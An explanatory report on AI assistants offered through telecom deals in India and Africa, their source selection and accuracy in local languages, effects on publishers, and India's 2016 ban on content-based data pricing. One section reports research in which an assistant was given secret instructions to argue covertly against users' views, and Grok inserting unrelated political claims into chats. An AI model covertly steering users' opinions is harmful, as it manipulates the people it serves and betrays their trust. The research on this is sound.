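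Airtel stopped accepting new claims for a free year of Perplexity Pro after 16 January. Rahul M (2026) reports in *Airtel Discontinues Free Perplexity Pro Offer Worth Rs 17,000* that earlier claimants kept their year, while Airtel offered eligible customers a year of Adobe Express Premium, a design tool, instead. An operator can replace an assistant with a different kind of product when a deal ends. Customers who relied on Perplexity Pro but had not yet claimed the free year had no comparable offer from Airtel.

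The first free years of Perplexity in India ended in July 2026. By August, downloads there had fallen sharply, but use had held up and revenue was rising, according to Begeek's *En Inde, le pari fou de Perplexity commence enfin à payer* (2026). Sacra estimates that revenue from purchases and subscriptions was roughly 60% higher between February and mid-August than while the offer was open.

Sacra treats this as an early sign that people who came for the free plan are starting to pay, but the evidence is weak. Nobody's free year expired before July, so none of those users had to decide whether to pay during most of the period Sacra measures. Some of the increase probably came from new users who could no longer claim the plan for free. Sacra also cannot separate people who chose to pay from those whose subscriptions renewed automatically, and many users had given Perplexity their card details.

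OpenAI's offer had closed to new users by February 2026. While it was open, it cost the company much of its Indian revenue. ChatGPT's in-app purchase revenue there fell 33% in November and another 32% in December, to less than half its October level. India accounted for about 20% of global downloads of generative AI apps but only about 1% of spending in them.

The first free years of ChatGPT Go ended on 4 November 2026, according to Business Today's *Your free ChatGPT Go year may end soon* (2026). Subscriptions renew at 399 rupees a month unless the user cancels, according to Business Today's *ChatGPT Go, Gemini Pro, Perplexity Pro* (2026). Kanchwala (2026) reports in *ChatGPT Go India Users Get Three Months For Just ₹99* that some users who tried to cancel could pay 99 rupees a month, about a quarter of the renewal price, for three months if they told OpenAI that the price was too high and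 that they were considering Gemini.

A user who cancels can go back to the ordinary free version, which has lower limits. In August OpenAI announced that it would show advertisements in India on both that version and Go. *ChatGPT to run ads in India for users of Free, Go tiers* (Gupta, 2026) reports that OpenAI has promised that advertisers will not see people's chats and that advertisements will not appear beside topics such as health and politics. Free users therefore bring in money even if they never subscribe, which gives OpenAI a reason to keep them.

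It is too early to know how many Go users will pay. People who joined later will reach the end of their free year in the following months, and users whose plans renew automatically may take a month or two to cancel. Jio's offer lasts 18 months, so Google will not bill its first users until about May 2027.

### How far people rely on one assistant

The figures from Sensor Tower, OpenAI and the African projects show many users in India and much lighter use in the poorest countries. They include very little about what else those people read, watch or hear, and they do not show any place where one AI assistant is most people's main source of information.

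India has the most ChatGPT users. In January 2026, its 180 million monthly users were fewer than 18% of the country's more than one billion internet users. Daily users were about 7% the previous December. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Executive Says India Is ChatGPT’s Largest Market by Weekly Users* (2026) reports that Prabhjeet Singh, OpenAI's managing director for India, said in November that the Indian audience had doubled since January. He gave no total, but OpenAI's chief executive had put it at more than 100 million a week in February. Doubling a number of about that size would give around 200 million weekly users, or a fifth of the country's internet users.

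ChatGPT has a larger share of daily users than of monthly users. The four assistants in the table have 329 million monthly users in total, and ChatGPT has 55% of them, though this total counts a person who uses two assistants twice. If a fifth of Perplexity's users opened it each day, it had about 4 million daily users, and ChatGPT had nearly 80% of the daily total for the three assistants with figures. Many Indians therefore try several assistants but return mostly to one. Business Today's *ChatGPT’s dominance is fading* (2026) reported that ChatGPT's worldwide market share had fallen below 50%, although it had more than 1.1 billion monthly users.

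Meta AI could belong higher in this ranking, because Sensor Tower's count of 12 million users may leave out people who talk to it inside WhatsApp. Those 12 million probably used the separate Meta AI app.

India is a middle-income country with some of the world's cheapest data, so its figures are a poor guide to low-income countries. The African services described earlier were used much less. AfriGPT, Africell's text-message assistant, handles less than one interaction a day for every thousand people in Sierra Leone. The median teacher in the chatbot study there and the average caller to Viamo's line in Zambia asked three questions a month or fewer. People who consult an assistant this rarely must be getting most of their information elsewhere.

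Each of these projects counted the users of only one service, so their figures cannot establish a national rate of AI use or a market share. A teacher who rarely wrote to the study's chatbot may have used ChatGPT more often. OpenAI publishes data on how use of its individual plans varies by region and language, which could help estimate national rates, but the data cover only ChatGPT. OpenAI also finds that people send more messages a day the longer they have used the service. If that holds in poorer countries, today's light users may become more dependent.

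The use of assistants for health advice and news is harder to measure, because counting the people who open an app does not show what they ask. Viamo's interviews with callers about health questions do not show how many depended on the answers. Researchers could find out by asking a random sample of adults where they last looked for health advice or news, and whether they checked it anywhere else. The sample would need to include people who have only a basic phone or a WhatsApp bundle, because they have the fewest other sources online and Sensor Tower's app figures are likely to miss them.

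## What users gain and lose when one assistant answers for the web

An assistant saves the user time and data by choosing and reading the pages itself. Its answer is often better than anything they would have found alone, but they rarely learn what it passed over.

### From a question to an answer

Suppose a nursing student in Ibadan asks an assistant, in Yorùbá, what Nigeria's fertility rate was in 2023. The assistant's software begins every conversation with a system prompt, a set of instructions written by the company behind the assistant. The model may answer from what it learned in training, or it may search. If it searches, the software sends queries to a search engine or a document collection and passes extracts from a few pages to the model. The model writes its answer from these extracts and its training, and the app adds links to some of the pages.

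| Step | What the provider controls | What the student sees |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Tone, length, subjects to avoid, views to favour | Nothing |
| Memory | Which texts the model trained on, and how recent they are | Very little |
| Search | When to search, and in which index | Sometimes a notice that a search is running |
| Selection | How the system ranks pages, and which publishers have contracts | The pages it cites, but not the ones it rejected |
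| Writing | How much detail to keep, and how certain to sound | The finished text |
| Links | Whether to show sources, and how many | Usually a handful, sometimes none |

On a search page, the student would at least see the titles of results she did not open. If the health ministry and a newspaper gave different figures, both sources might appear in the results, while an assistant could give one figure without mentioning the other.

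### How narrow the sources were

Arcep's *Generative AI* (2026), a report by the French telecoms regulator, includes tests of the sources that assistants cite. PEReN, the French government's centre of expertise on digital platforms, ran the tests on Mistral, Gemini and Perplexity between February and September 2025. It used 800 questions, such as "How do antibiotics fight infections?", divided equally among politics, science, history and general subjects. It put each question to each service 20 times, asking for sources in half the runs. This produced 16,000 answers per service and about 200,000 citations in total, or roughly four per answer. The report calls the services A, B and C without saying which is which.

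Each answer typically cited three to seven sources. The citations covered 9,206 domains, but 185 of them (2%) received more than 49% of all citations. Wikipedia ranked first for every service, and homework-help sites such as studysmarter.fr also ranked high. Most domains (72%) received ten citations or fewer. A site cited every time one service answered a particular question would have received 20. Most sites therefore appeared only intermittently, and a student who asked once might never see them.

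These figures do not prove that assistants narrow what people read. PEReN did not measure how concentrated Google's results were, and a few popular sites dominate search results too. Its questions also resembled school assignments, which suit an encyclopaedia. For service C, citations were more concentrated in science and history than in politics and general subjects.

PEReN found that the overlap between the services' citations and Google's top five results was only 19% to 32%, so the assistants often drew on different pages from those a searcher would see first. The services also differed from each other, and some sites that one cited often were almost absent from another's citations. Users had little influence over this selection, as the services tended to return much the same number and type of sources even when asked for a particular kind.

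### Whether the links worked and supported the answer

Services A and C showed sources almost every time, while B usually did so only on request. PEReN's software then tried to open every link. More than 90% worked in most subjects, but fewer than 90% did in politics. Some of the failed links led to real pages that refused access, and others were expired or invented addresses. Service B had a high rate of both kinds of failure, especially when the question included a request for sources.

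PEReN used a separate language model to check whether each cited page supported the answer. The model gave each page 1 for full support, 0.5 for partial support and 0 for none, and an answer's score was the average across its sources. Staff checked a sample by hand. In every test, at least half of the answers scored 1 and three-quarters scored at least 0.75. Scores were lower for politics than for other subjects.

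The results are fairly reassuring, but a full score means only that the cited pages agree with the answer. Those pages may be wrong, or the assistant may have missed a better one. PEReN also tested the services through their developer interfaces, so the consumer apps may behave differently. The companies have since released newer models.

Media partnerships made little visible difference to which sites were cited. PEReN asked news questions without naming a source, with a request to cite a media partner of the AI company, and with a request to cite another outlet. Partners received between 0% and 3% of citations when no source was named. When PEReN requested a partner, their share reached 3.5% for service A, 5.9% for B and up to 12% for C, so even users who asked for a partner's site would rarely have got it. PEReN warns that some agreements may not have taken effect yet, or may apply to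 other products, so these results cannot rule out an influence elsewhere.

### Errors in local facts and local languages

PEReN's questions were mostly on subjects that French websites cover well. The student in Ibadan would get worse answers. *NaijaFacts* (Afolabi, Kozodoi and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models, without a search tool, on 100 questions about official statistics. Native speakers in Nigeria wrote the questions in Yorùbá, Igbo, Hausa and Nigerian Pidgin and translated them into English. The researchers then asked the equivalent questions about the United States and the United Kingdom.

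| Correct answers, average of eight models | United States | United Kingdom | Nigeria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asked in English | 50.2% | 49.2% | 20.1% |
| Asked in Yorùbá | 26.6% | 27.5% | 11.2% |

Asking the Nigerian questions in Yorùbá instead of English lowered accuracy by 9 points, while asking in English about Nigeria instead of the United States lowered it by 30. Requesting answers in English to questions in Nigerian languages barely changed accuracy. So the models mostly lacked the facts, and better translation would not have helped much. No model exceeded 31% on the Nigerian questions in any language, although the three strongest scored 66% to 79% on the American and British ones.

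The gap is mainly in statistics. Afolabi and colleagues tested one of the strongest models, Claude Opus 5, on questions in English about all 54 African countries. It got 96% right on culture and 98% on politics, but only 26% on statistics. The researchers think this is because official figures sit in tables inside PDF reports, while models learn mostly from prose. Their Nigerian test is narrow, since 81 of its 100 questions draw on a single survey report. Few people ask for fertility rates, but a nurse or a local journalist might, and a model that answers questions about the country's politics well may seem just as reliable on its statistics.

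A search tool should help, because the figures are public. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026) measured how much search helps with news. Over two weeks in February 2026, the researchers gave six chatbots with live search 2,100 multiple-choice questions based on the same day's BBC reports in English, French for Africa, Arabic, Hindi, Russian and Turkish. When they turned search off, accuracy fell from 89–97% to 51–61% in the models they compared.

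With search on, average accuracy was 89% to 91% in five of the languages but 79% in Hindi. More than 70% of all errors happened because the chatbot found the wrong page or no useful page. For Hindi questions, the chatbots cited English Wikipedia more often than any Hindi news outlet. In one case, the BBC's Hindi article reported that Indians made up 7% of the world's merchant sailors, but the chatbot used the figure of 10% to 12% from English-language sources. Such an answer would score well on PEReN's test because its source supports it. The user would see fluent Hindi and a working link, but no sign that a Hindi report gave a different figure.

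Some of the Hindi gap arose because the BBC's Hindi service covers more local stories, and chatbots answer questions about these less accurately in any language. The test also made answering easier by offering multiple-choice options. Without them, accuracy fell by 16 to 17 points in a one-day check. When a false detail was added to the question, models that had scored 88% to 96% scored only 19% to 70%. The study included no African language, so the good result for African news in French is little evidence of how well chatbots would do in Hausa or Yorùbá.

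Many speakers of Indian languages type them in Latin letters. *Script Gap* (Khullar, Desai and colleagues, 2025) tested how well models judge how urgently people need care, using real messages about pregnancy and newborn babies in five Indian languages and Nepali. The models did up to 24 points worse when the messages were in Latin letters. The researchers estimate that this gap could cause nearly 2 million extra errors at the health organisation they worked with.

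Models are weakest in languages with very little text online. *Is MT Ready for the Next Crisis or Pandemic?* (2026) reports that models frequently invented content when translating Dinka, from South Sudan, and Kanuri, from around Lake Chad, into English. In medical conversations, they often made up the entire set of translations. A health worker who relied on such a translation would be responding to symptoms the patient never described.

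### When an answer is better than the alternative

These error rates matter less to someone whose other sources are bad or unaffordable. In Sierra Leone, raters found the chatbot's answers to teachers' questions more helpful than Google's results, and callers to Viamo's voice line in Zambia could ask questions on phones that cannot open a web page. Arcep worries about the loss of choice but accepts that a single clear answer helps people who are not used to searching, and that an assistant can adapt an explanation to what they already understand.

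For someone with no other source, who would act on whatever the assistant says, asking is worthwhile if:

chance of a right answer × its benefit > chance of a wrong answer × its harm

If the assistant is right 90% of the time, relying on it does more good than harm on average only when the benefit of a right answer is more than a ninth of the harm from a wrong one. An explanation of photosynthesis easily meets this condition because a mistake does little harm. A drug dose may not, since a wrong dose can do a hundred times more harm than a right one does good. At the 20% accuracy that Afolabi and colleagues found for Nigerian statistics, the benefit would have to be more than four times the harm.

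The rule understates the assistant's value because people do not act on every answer. A caller may take a worrying one to a nurse, who can correct it. But the rule overstates that value if a convincing answer stops the caller from seeing the nurse at all. The studies of error rates did not measure either response. They suggest that people with few alternatives gain most from general explanations in major languages, and least from local figures and urgent medical advice in languages with little text online.

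### What publishers lose

Assistants need pages that other people write, and those people often depend on visitors for their income. The best evidence about those visits comes from Google, which now puts an AI summary above many search results. In a Pew Research Center study of about 900 American internet users, people who saw a summary clicked through to an outside site in only 8% of cases, according to Arcep, and clicked a link inside the summary 1% of the time, according to Columbia Journalism Review.

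Visits from Google search to more than 2,500 news sites fell 33% in the year to November 2025, according to the University of Oxford's *News publishers expect search traffic to fall by more than 40%*. Abu-Fadel's *Publishers test AI search strategies as Google referrals fall 40%* (2026) reports a 40% fall between July 2025 and July 2026 in a later sample of hundreds of publishers, twice as steep as the fall the year before. Both figures come from Chartbeat, which measures web traffic.

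Small publishers have lost the largest share of their search traffic. Axios' *Small publishers hit hardest by search traffic declines* (2026) used Chartbeat data to show that search referrals fell 60% over two years for sites with 1,000 to 10,000 daily page views, and 22% for large sites. A small specialist site may depend on search for its readers, while a well-known newspaper has readers who visit it directly or use its app.

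Individual companies report very different results. The American publisher Ziff Davis said it lost about 37% of its unpaid traffic from Google (Southern, 2026, *Ziff Davis Says Organic Google Referrals Fell About 37%*). DMG Media, which owns the Daily Mail, told the British competition authority that the share of people clicking its links had fallen by as much as 89% (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *Publishers report traffic losses as Google expands AI search*). That figure is a worst case and a poor guide to the company's total traffic. Le Monde reported no loss of audience since the summaries arrived in France (Southern, 2026, *Le Monde Says AI Overviews Haven't Hurt Its Audience So Far*).

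AI is probably responsible for much of the decline, but nobody in these reports has measured how much. Briefly's *AI Is Still Hammering News Sites, Google Search and Social Referrals Plunge* quotes Nic Newman of the Reuters Institute, which commissioned the 33% figure, as writing that it was "not clear how much of this is down to AI overviews". He noted that Google had largely kept the summaries away from hard news, and that search traffic to American sites rose for several months after the summaries first appeared.

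These figures describe Google's summaries, mostly for publishers in richer countries, and may not apply to assistants in Africa. Google showed few local sites in the Sierra Leone study, so local sites there had little search traffic to lose. The bigger risk may be that nobody starts new ones. A health site in Krio, Sierra Leone's most widely spoken language, would need readers to attract advertisers or donors. If an assistant used its pages without sending readers to them, the site could close, leaving the assistant with less local material. A publicly funded site would be safer, since its funders could count an accurate answer as a success even without a visit.

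### How far an assistant can change opinions

The company that controls the answers could also use them to persuade. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested how well AI persuades people when it tries openly. People in Britain rated a political proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or a model, typically for 14 minutes, and rated it again. The models moved opinion 4.6 points further than 56 elite debaters, who had chosen the topics and prepared for them, and 5.9 points further than professional canvassers.

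In another experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with people who had talked about something else, those who talked to canvassers gave about 7 pence more on average, and those who talked to the model gave about 21 pence more.

The effects mostly faded. In a follow-up five to ten months after the political conversations, the models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The donation appeal had no detectable effect on a new donation decision about four and a half months later.

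The models' advantage seems to come from the number of factual claims they make. They made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited them to human message lengths and typing speeds, they made about 12 and did no better than coached debaters. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones, and people who heard more false claims were hardly more likely to think their partner had lied.

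A text-message service such as AfriGPT can fit very few claims in a message, so it would probably persuade less than an app that sends long replies. Its users would still find it hard to spot false claims. Persuasiveness also depends on the model. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) compared seven models in experiments with 19,145 people and found Claude models the most persuasive and Grok the least.

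These experiments began with a conversation about politics, which everyday users may never start. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested persuasion without that starting point. They built an assistant and paid 3,160 voters in three American states to use it. After a four-week introduction, one group's assistant had secret instructions to argue against each user's view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. The other two groups had an ordinary assistant, and one of them also had an openly persuasive conversation at the end.

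| | Change in attitude, in standard deviations | Change in support for a $1,500 monthly payment |
|---|---|---|
| Eight weeks of covert argument | 0.034 | 1 percentage point |
| One open conversation | 0.36 | 21 percentage points |

The 1-point change is too small to distinguish from zero, with a 95% interval of −1.6 to 3.7 points. The covert argument often didn't reach the people it targeted. After five weeks, only a third of the group had seen basic income mentioned. The researchers then added suggested topics and an economics news story to everyone's assistant, which raised the share to 60% by the end.

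If the covert instructions affected only people who saw the subject mentioned, the average effect on them was about 0.057 standard deviations (0.034 ÷ 0.60), still less than a sixth of the effect of one open conversation. Most of these people saw the argument only a few times, usually as a passing remark. In a separate test, the researchers paid users to discuss social media with an assistant that had similar instructions to favour it. Their views moved by 0.168 standard deviations, and a shift of 0.101 remained three weeks later.

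Velez and colleagues conclude that a company would have to persuade openly to have much effect, which users would notice and regulators could more easily control. Their experiment is good evidence against the fear that occasional hidden remarks will transform public opinion. It is weaker evidence about people who rely on one assistant for political news, because they would raise the subject themselves. Neither this experiment nor Hackenburg and colleagues' tested the effect of leaving out facts or choosing sources that favor one side, which a provider could do without appearing to argue.

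### One supplier for everyone

On the open web, a site's owner can close it, raise its price or give in to a government while other sites carry on. If most people in a country get their answers from one assistant, the same decision by the company that runs it affects all of them at once. Velez and colleagues describe how, in May 2025, Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments. Users noticed because the claims were out of place. A change to how an assistant answers questions about an election could reach just as many people and be much harder to spot.

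Perplexity's card requirement in India and the end of Free Basics in Egypt each affected users across a whole country at once. A government that wants to suppress a report on the open web has to block or pressure many publishers, but with one dominant assistant it could pressure a single company. Users might be unable to tell a censored answer from an incomplete one.

An outage can start with any of several companies. A WhatsApp chatbot like the one in Sierra Leone needs the mobile network, WhatsApp and the model provider to be working at the same time. Suppose each works 99% of the time and they fail independently:

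0.99 × 0.99 × 0.99 ≈ 0.97

The chatbot would then be unavailable for about 21 hours in a 30-day month, compared with about 7 hours for the network alone. Being able to switch to a second assistant with a different app and model would cut the user's time without any assistant to about 7.5 hours, nearly all of it due to network outages. These figures depend on the 99% assumption.

Having several assistants to choose from helps less with mistakes, because different models can make the same ones. Suzgun and colleagues found that models from all four providers made similar wrong substitutions on Hindi questions, and all eight models in the Nigerian test did badly. A user who checks one assistant against another may take a shared error for confirmation. Central control does make errors quicker to correct. When the Sierra Leone service changed models, every teacher got the better one without doing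 anything, whereas outdated web pages can stay online for years.

### Where the comparison with Free Basics holds

Free Basics and an AI assistant both put a company between people with little data and the publishers whose work they use.

| | Free Basics | AI assistant |
|---|---|---|
| What the user gets | Links to a fixed list of sites, 74 in Pakistan in 2016 | A written answer to almost any question |
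| Who writes the text | The publishers | The model, partly from publishers' pages |
| What a publisher must do | Apply, and build a simplified site | Let the company's software read its pages |
| How much of the selection users can see | The whole list | A few links |
| Data cost of switching to a rival | The full price of the rival's data | Almost nothing for another text assistant |

The comparison holds best for the terms of access. Both companies can see what people look for, and both can withdraw a free service that users depend on. Nothias makes the same comparison in NYU's *Digital Power Dynamics*. He recalls the charges for Facebook's supposedly free version and warns, as companies roll out free AI tools, that "we should never conflate free of charge and free."

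AI assistants offer more breadth than Free Basics, whose users had to pay to reach most of the web and often ran into that limit. A good assistant can explain algebra, draft a letter and discuss a rash in the same conversation, which makes it far more useful to someone with no money for data. Trying a second assistant is also easy, although people may not have ready access to one where a company keeps rivals out of its messaging app.

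Assistants are much harder for outsiders to check than Free Basics was. Nothias had to find out for himself where Free Basics was available, but anyone who opened it could count the sites and see who was missing. PEReN had to collect 48,000 answers to learn which sources three assistants preferred, and its results cover only one set of questions. Nothias wants institutions to publish basic facts about digital services, as they do for newspaper circulation and television audiences. An institution that covered assistants would also have to keep asking them questions, since the answers change with every new model.

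The two kinds of gateway are most alike for people who have run out of data, because they cannot follow a link out of either one without paying.

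## Banning price differences by content: India's 2016 rule and others

In February 2016, India banned phone operators from charging different prices for data depending on what customers use it for. The ban ended Free Basics in India, the country with the most people offline, and it still limits the AI deals that operators there can offer.

### Two free offers and 2.4 million comments

Internet.org, later renamed Free Basics, reached India in February 2015 through Reliance Communications, one of the smaller operators. In April, its larger rival Airtel announced Airtel Zero, a sponsored data platform on which app makers would pay for their users' traffic.

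On 9 December 2015, the Telecom Regulatory Authority of India (TRAI) opened a consultation on whether operators should be allowed to price data differently for different websites, apps or platforms. TRAI was already consulting on rules for internet services such as messaging apps, and that earlier consultation drew millions of responses, according to Legally India's *Response to the Consultation Paper on OTT Services and Net Neutrality*.

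Facebook bought newspaper advertisements and invited its Indian users to send TRAI a ready-made message in support of Free Basics. The Hindu (2016) reports that TRAI called this a "crude" attempt to turn the consultation into an "orchestrated opinion poll". By then, the newspaper also reports, an order from TRAI had put Free Basics on hold in India.

TRAI received about 2.4 million comments, but they are poor evidence of what Indians wanted, because Facebook's prompt reached only people who were already online and most individual commenters did not answer TRAI's questions. TRAI's *Prohibition of Discriminatory Tariffs for Data Services Regulations, 2016* (2016) also counts responses from 15 operators, 8 operators' associations and 42 other organisations. TRAI issued the rule on 8 February, 61 days after it opened the consultation.

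### What the rule prohibits

An operator may not "offer or charge discriminatory tariffs for data services on the basis of content". Content means anything a person can reach or send over the internet, and a tariff includes free data and refunds as well as prices. The rule therefore bans zero-rating, partial discounts and social bundles. An operator cannot charge less for one social network than for another, or less for shopping than for video.

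A second clause prohibits agreements that have the same effect. For example, an operator would break the rule if it charged everyone the same full price for data and then refunded customers for the data they used on one particular site. The rule binds operators, not content companies, so TRAI could not fine Facebook under it, but TRAI could stop every operator in India from carrying Free Basics.

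Operators may still cut the price of reaching emergency services, or cut prices during a grave public emergency, if they report the change to TRAI within seven working days. The rule does not cover closed networks, such as a company intranet, whose data never crosses the internet, unless an operator uses one to evade the ban. Prices may also vary for reasons unrelated to content, and TRAI's example is a limited amount of free data that works on the whole internet.

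The fine is 50,000 rupees a day (about $735 at the time), up to a maximum of 5 million rupees. That is very little for a company with tens of millions of customers, so TRAI's power to order an operator to withdraw an offer matters more. Customers who had already bought a prohibited pack could keep it for up to six months.

### Why TRAI chose a general ban

TRAI acknowledged that free access to a few services might bring people online and lead some of them to pay for the rest. But it thought the risks were greater in a country where most people had never used the internet, because their knowledge and outlook would depend on what operators selected. It also asked how people who were offline because they could not afford data would later pay for it.

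In *India Rejects Facebook's Zero-Rating "Free Basics" Program on Net Neutrality Grounds* (2016), Sloan, an American telecoms lawyer, answers that people might rearrange their spending once they knew what the internet was worth to them. He argues that operators must have expected this too, since they gave the data away without being paid. The surveys described earlier do not settle the matter, because they reached few of the people TRAI was asking about. Most users of free services had bought data before, so they could already afford some.

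TRAI also called internet access an "experience good", which people can judge only by using it, and concluded that clearer information about free offers would not protect newcomers. Sloan drew the opposite conclusion, replying that using part of the internet is also experience and would make people want more of it. Whether it would depends on how much the free part resembles the rest. Wikipedia's text gives a fair idea of what a website can do, but a version of Facebook without pictures or video is a poor guide to what a data bundle can buy.

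On competition, TRAI argued that large content companies could bargain for better terms than small ones, and that operators might favour their own services. This argument applies much more strongly to Airtel Zero than to Free Basics, which charged publishers no fee. TRAI also argued that content-based pricing could compromise the architecture of the internet, because an operator controls only one edge of the network and relies on others to carry the data. This is the least convincing part of its case, because an operator that makes Wikipedia free still carries the same packets over the same routes.

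TRAI based its legal reasoning partly on operators' licences, which guaranteed subscribers unrestricted access to all lawful content. It regarded a price difference as an indirect restriction on that access. It also cited court rulings that free speech includes the right to receive a range of views, and a 1999 order against discriminating between subscribers of the same class. Facebook objected that Free Basics was free to every subscriber of a participating operator, so it discriminated against nobody. Facebook's reading fits the 1999 order better, since that order was about differences between subscribers, not between the content they opened. The new rule made the dispute irrelevant by explicitly banning price differences based on content.

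TRAI considered reviewing offers one at a time but gave three reasons against it, taken from the legal scholar Barbara van Schewick. Companies would not know in advance what was legal. Each investigation would take time and money, and operators would try to distinguish every new offer from those already rejected. Start-ups, non-profit groups and users would also struggle to argue a case against a well-funded company. Supporters of a ban had also argued that once such offers spread, their effects might be impossible to measure or reverse. Sloan thought TRAI should have waited to see whether Facebook kept its promises, but waiting would have given Free Basics time to gain millions of users who would lose the service if TRAI later closed it.

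### Facebook's case for reviewing each offer

Facebook agreed in its January 2016 submission that some zero-rating was harmful. It wrote that an operator giving free data only to its own music service would be highly suspect, and that a surcharge for reaching particular content would plainly violate net neutrality. It proposed that TRAI examine each offer and ask whether the operator owned the free service, whether the content company paid the operator, and whether the offer served the public interest. It argued that Free Basics would pass because no money changed hands and any operator or qualifying developer could join.

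If TRAI prohibited differential pricing, Facebook wanted an exception for non-commercial programmes. Developers would join these programmes for free, technical standards would be open, and independent reviewers could order a programme to admit a developer it had wrongly excluded. Facebook also offered to let TRAI make Facebook's commitments binding, including a promise to show no advertisements in the Free Basics version of Facebook.

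This exception would have dealt with several complaints about admission. But Facebook's draft also required that a programme "must not generate revenue for a participating TSP" (the operator). Facebook's main argument for Free Basics was that more than half of users were paying for data within a month, so the programme could count as non-commercial only if TRAI ignored those later sales.

Facebook also complained that its opponents had no evidence of harm. The only concrete case it had found in the comments was a second-hand story about a German user who, along with some friends, had left a local social network for Facebook because of Facebook Zero. This was a fair criticism of claims that zero-rating had already done great damage, but a weaker answer to the worry that it would deter people from starting local services, because a service that never started would have no users to report the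 harm.

Some commenters had suggested giving everyone 5 megabytes of free data a day for the whole internet. Facebook objected that ordinary websites could use this up after a few pages. That estimate was reasonable, since 5 megabytes covers two pages at the average size Björkegren and colleagues measured in Sierra Leone. But it would also cover more than 600 text answers from an AI assistant, even after allowing generously for app traffic. An Indian operator could legally offer this free data today, and customers could use it with any assistant they liked.

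TRAI looked for such alternatives in May 2016, when it asked how a platform open to every operator's customers might provide free data without breaking the new rule, according to SFLC.in (2016), an Indian digital rights group that responded.

### What happened to access after the ban

Facebook withdrew Free Basics from India within days of the ruling. Rajan Mathews, the head of the operators' association, told The Hindu that differential pricing would have helped bring the next billion people online.

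Hundreds of millions of Indians still came online after the 2016 rule. India had about 426 million internet users in mid-2016, a third of its population, according to Legally India's *Net Neutrality*. The number had reached 806 million by July 2025, according to The Secretariat's *Airtel Is Giving Free Perplexity AI*, and passed one billion by January 2026. These counts may use different definitions, but that could not plausibly explain a doubling.

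The main reason was probably Reliance Jio, a new operator that opened to the public in September 2016, about seven months after the ban. It was a separate company from Reliance Communications. Jio gave new customers months of free data, and its rivals cut their prices to compete. The average price of a gigabyte fell from more than 200 rupees in 2015 to about 12 rupees in 2018. The ban did not prevent Jio's offer because the free data worked on the whole internet.

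The ban cannot have caused Jio's entry, because Jio had already spent years buying spectrum and building its network. It might have affected how operators competed afterwards. If zero-rating had been allowed, Jio and its rivals could have made their own video and music apps free and kept other data expensive. The price figures don't show whether they would have. But a company trying to win hundreds of millions of customers quickly had good reason to make all data cheap, with or without the ban.

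How many people could the ban have kept offline? In A4AI's survey, about six of the 1,000 Indian respondents had first come online through zero-rating. If the same share held among all 426 million users, that would be about 2.6 million people:

426 million × 6 ÷ 1,000 ≈ 2.6 million

The estimate depends on six people, so it could easily be off by a factor of two. It also reflects offers that had been on the market only briefly, mostly from one smaller operator, and Free Basics could have reached many more people through Airtel or Vodafone. Still, 2.6 million is less than 1% of the 380 million users India added between 2016 and 2025. Any loss probably fell mostly in the seven months before Jio opened, and on people too poor to buy data even at Jio's prices.

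Facebook had also argued that zero-rating helps small operators challenge large ones, and named Reliance as an Indian example. But Jio challenged the established operators with cheap general data, and Reliance Communications, which had carried Free Basics, closed its consumer mobile business in 2017, heavily indebted and in the middle of the price war. This does not refute Facebook's argument, because few newcomers have Jio's capital, and a small operator that cannot afford to give away the whole internet could perhaps still offer a few text pages for free.

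Comparing India with its neighbours gives little evidence that the ban did lasting harm. In 2024, about 48% of Indians lived within coverage but did not use mobile internet, according to GSMA, compared with roughly 57% of people in the rest of South Asia, where Pakistan and other countries had kept Free Basics. But India also had Jio, and the countries differ in income, schooling and women's phone ownership.

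Operators' records from early 2016 could distinguish between these explanations better than national totals. A researcher could track what people who had used Free Basics on Reliance Communications did after it closed. If they went offline until Jio's free data arrived, they lost several months of access because of the ban. If they bought small data bundles, as most zero-rating users elsewhere had done before, they lost some money but stayed online. To find out whether the ban made general data cheaper, the researcher would need operators' pricing plans from before and after the ruling, especially any showing that an operator replaced a zero-rated offer with a general price cut.

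### The 2018 licence rules

The 2016 rule covers only prices, so an operator could have charged the same for every video service and still made its own load faster. TRAI opened a wider consultation on net neutrality in January 2017, much of it about how operators manage traffic, according to SFLC.in (2017). The government accepted the resulting recommendations in July 2018 and added them to operators' licences. Operators may not block, slow or favour particular content, with exceptions for reasonable traffic management and for specialised services that need guaranteed connection quality. Outlook Business' *Airtel Wants to Give Priority to Its Postpaid Users* says the recommendations also required operators to tell users clearly how they manage traffic.

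A dispute in 2026 showed how closely both sets of rules are tied to content. Airtel launched Priority Postpaid, which uses network slicing to reserve part of its 5G network for customers on monthly contracts. Those customers get a steadier connection in crowded places, whatever they use it for. Kaur's *No Initial Net Neutrality Breach in Airtel’s 5G Priority Plans* (2026) reports that TRAI's preliminary view was that this did not breach net neutrality, though it continued to examine the effect on other users. Business Standard's *Airtel Priority Postpaid exposes blind spot in net neutrality framework* (2026) notes that Indian policy has focused for nearly a decade on stopping operators from favouring particular websites and apps.

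In August TRAI published draft rules that would allow network slicing and let operators charge different prices for 4G and 5G. The Pioneer's *TRAI issues draft service quality norms* (2026) reports that operators would have to show they had enough capacity before launching a slice, and that Jio and Vodafone Idea opposed the technique as discrimination against subscribers. Prepaid customers, who include most of the poorest users, could get a worse connection than contract customers even if no operator favoured any website.

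### Chile and the Netherlands

TRAI named Chile and the Netherlands as countries that had already barred differential pricing outright. Neither ban was as firm as that suggests.

Chile's 2010 net neutrality law, the first in the world, prohibited arbitrary discrimination between kinds of content but did not mention zero-rating. In 2014 the telecoms regulator, Subtel, decided that offers of free social media broke the law and told operators to end them by 1 June. Later that year it accepted Wikipedia Zero, which gave free access to the encyclopaedia. Chilean operators have since resumed selling plans that don't count WhatsApp and other social apps against the data allowance.

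The Dutch ban failed for a different reason. Facebook told TRAI in January 2016 that the Netherlands was already abolishing it to comply with new European Union rules, which called for case-by-case review. India's rule has proved more durable than Chile's or the Netherlands'. It explicitly bans content-based prices, so operators have less room to argue than they did under Chile's general wording, and no higher law requires India to repeal it.

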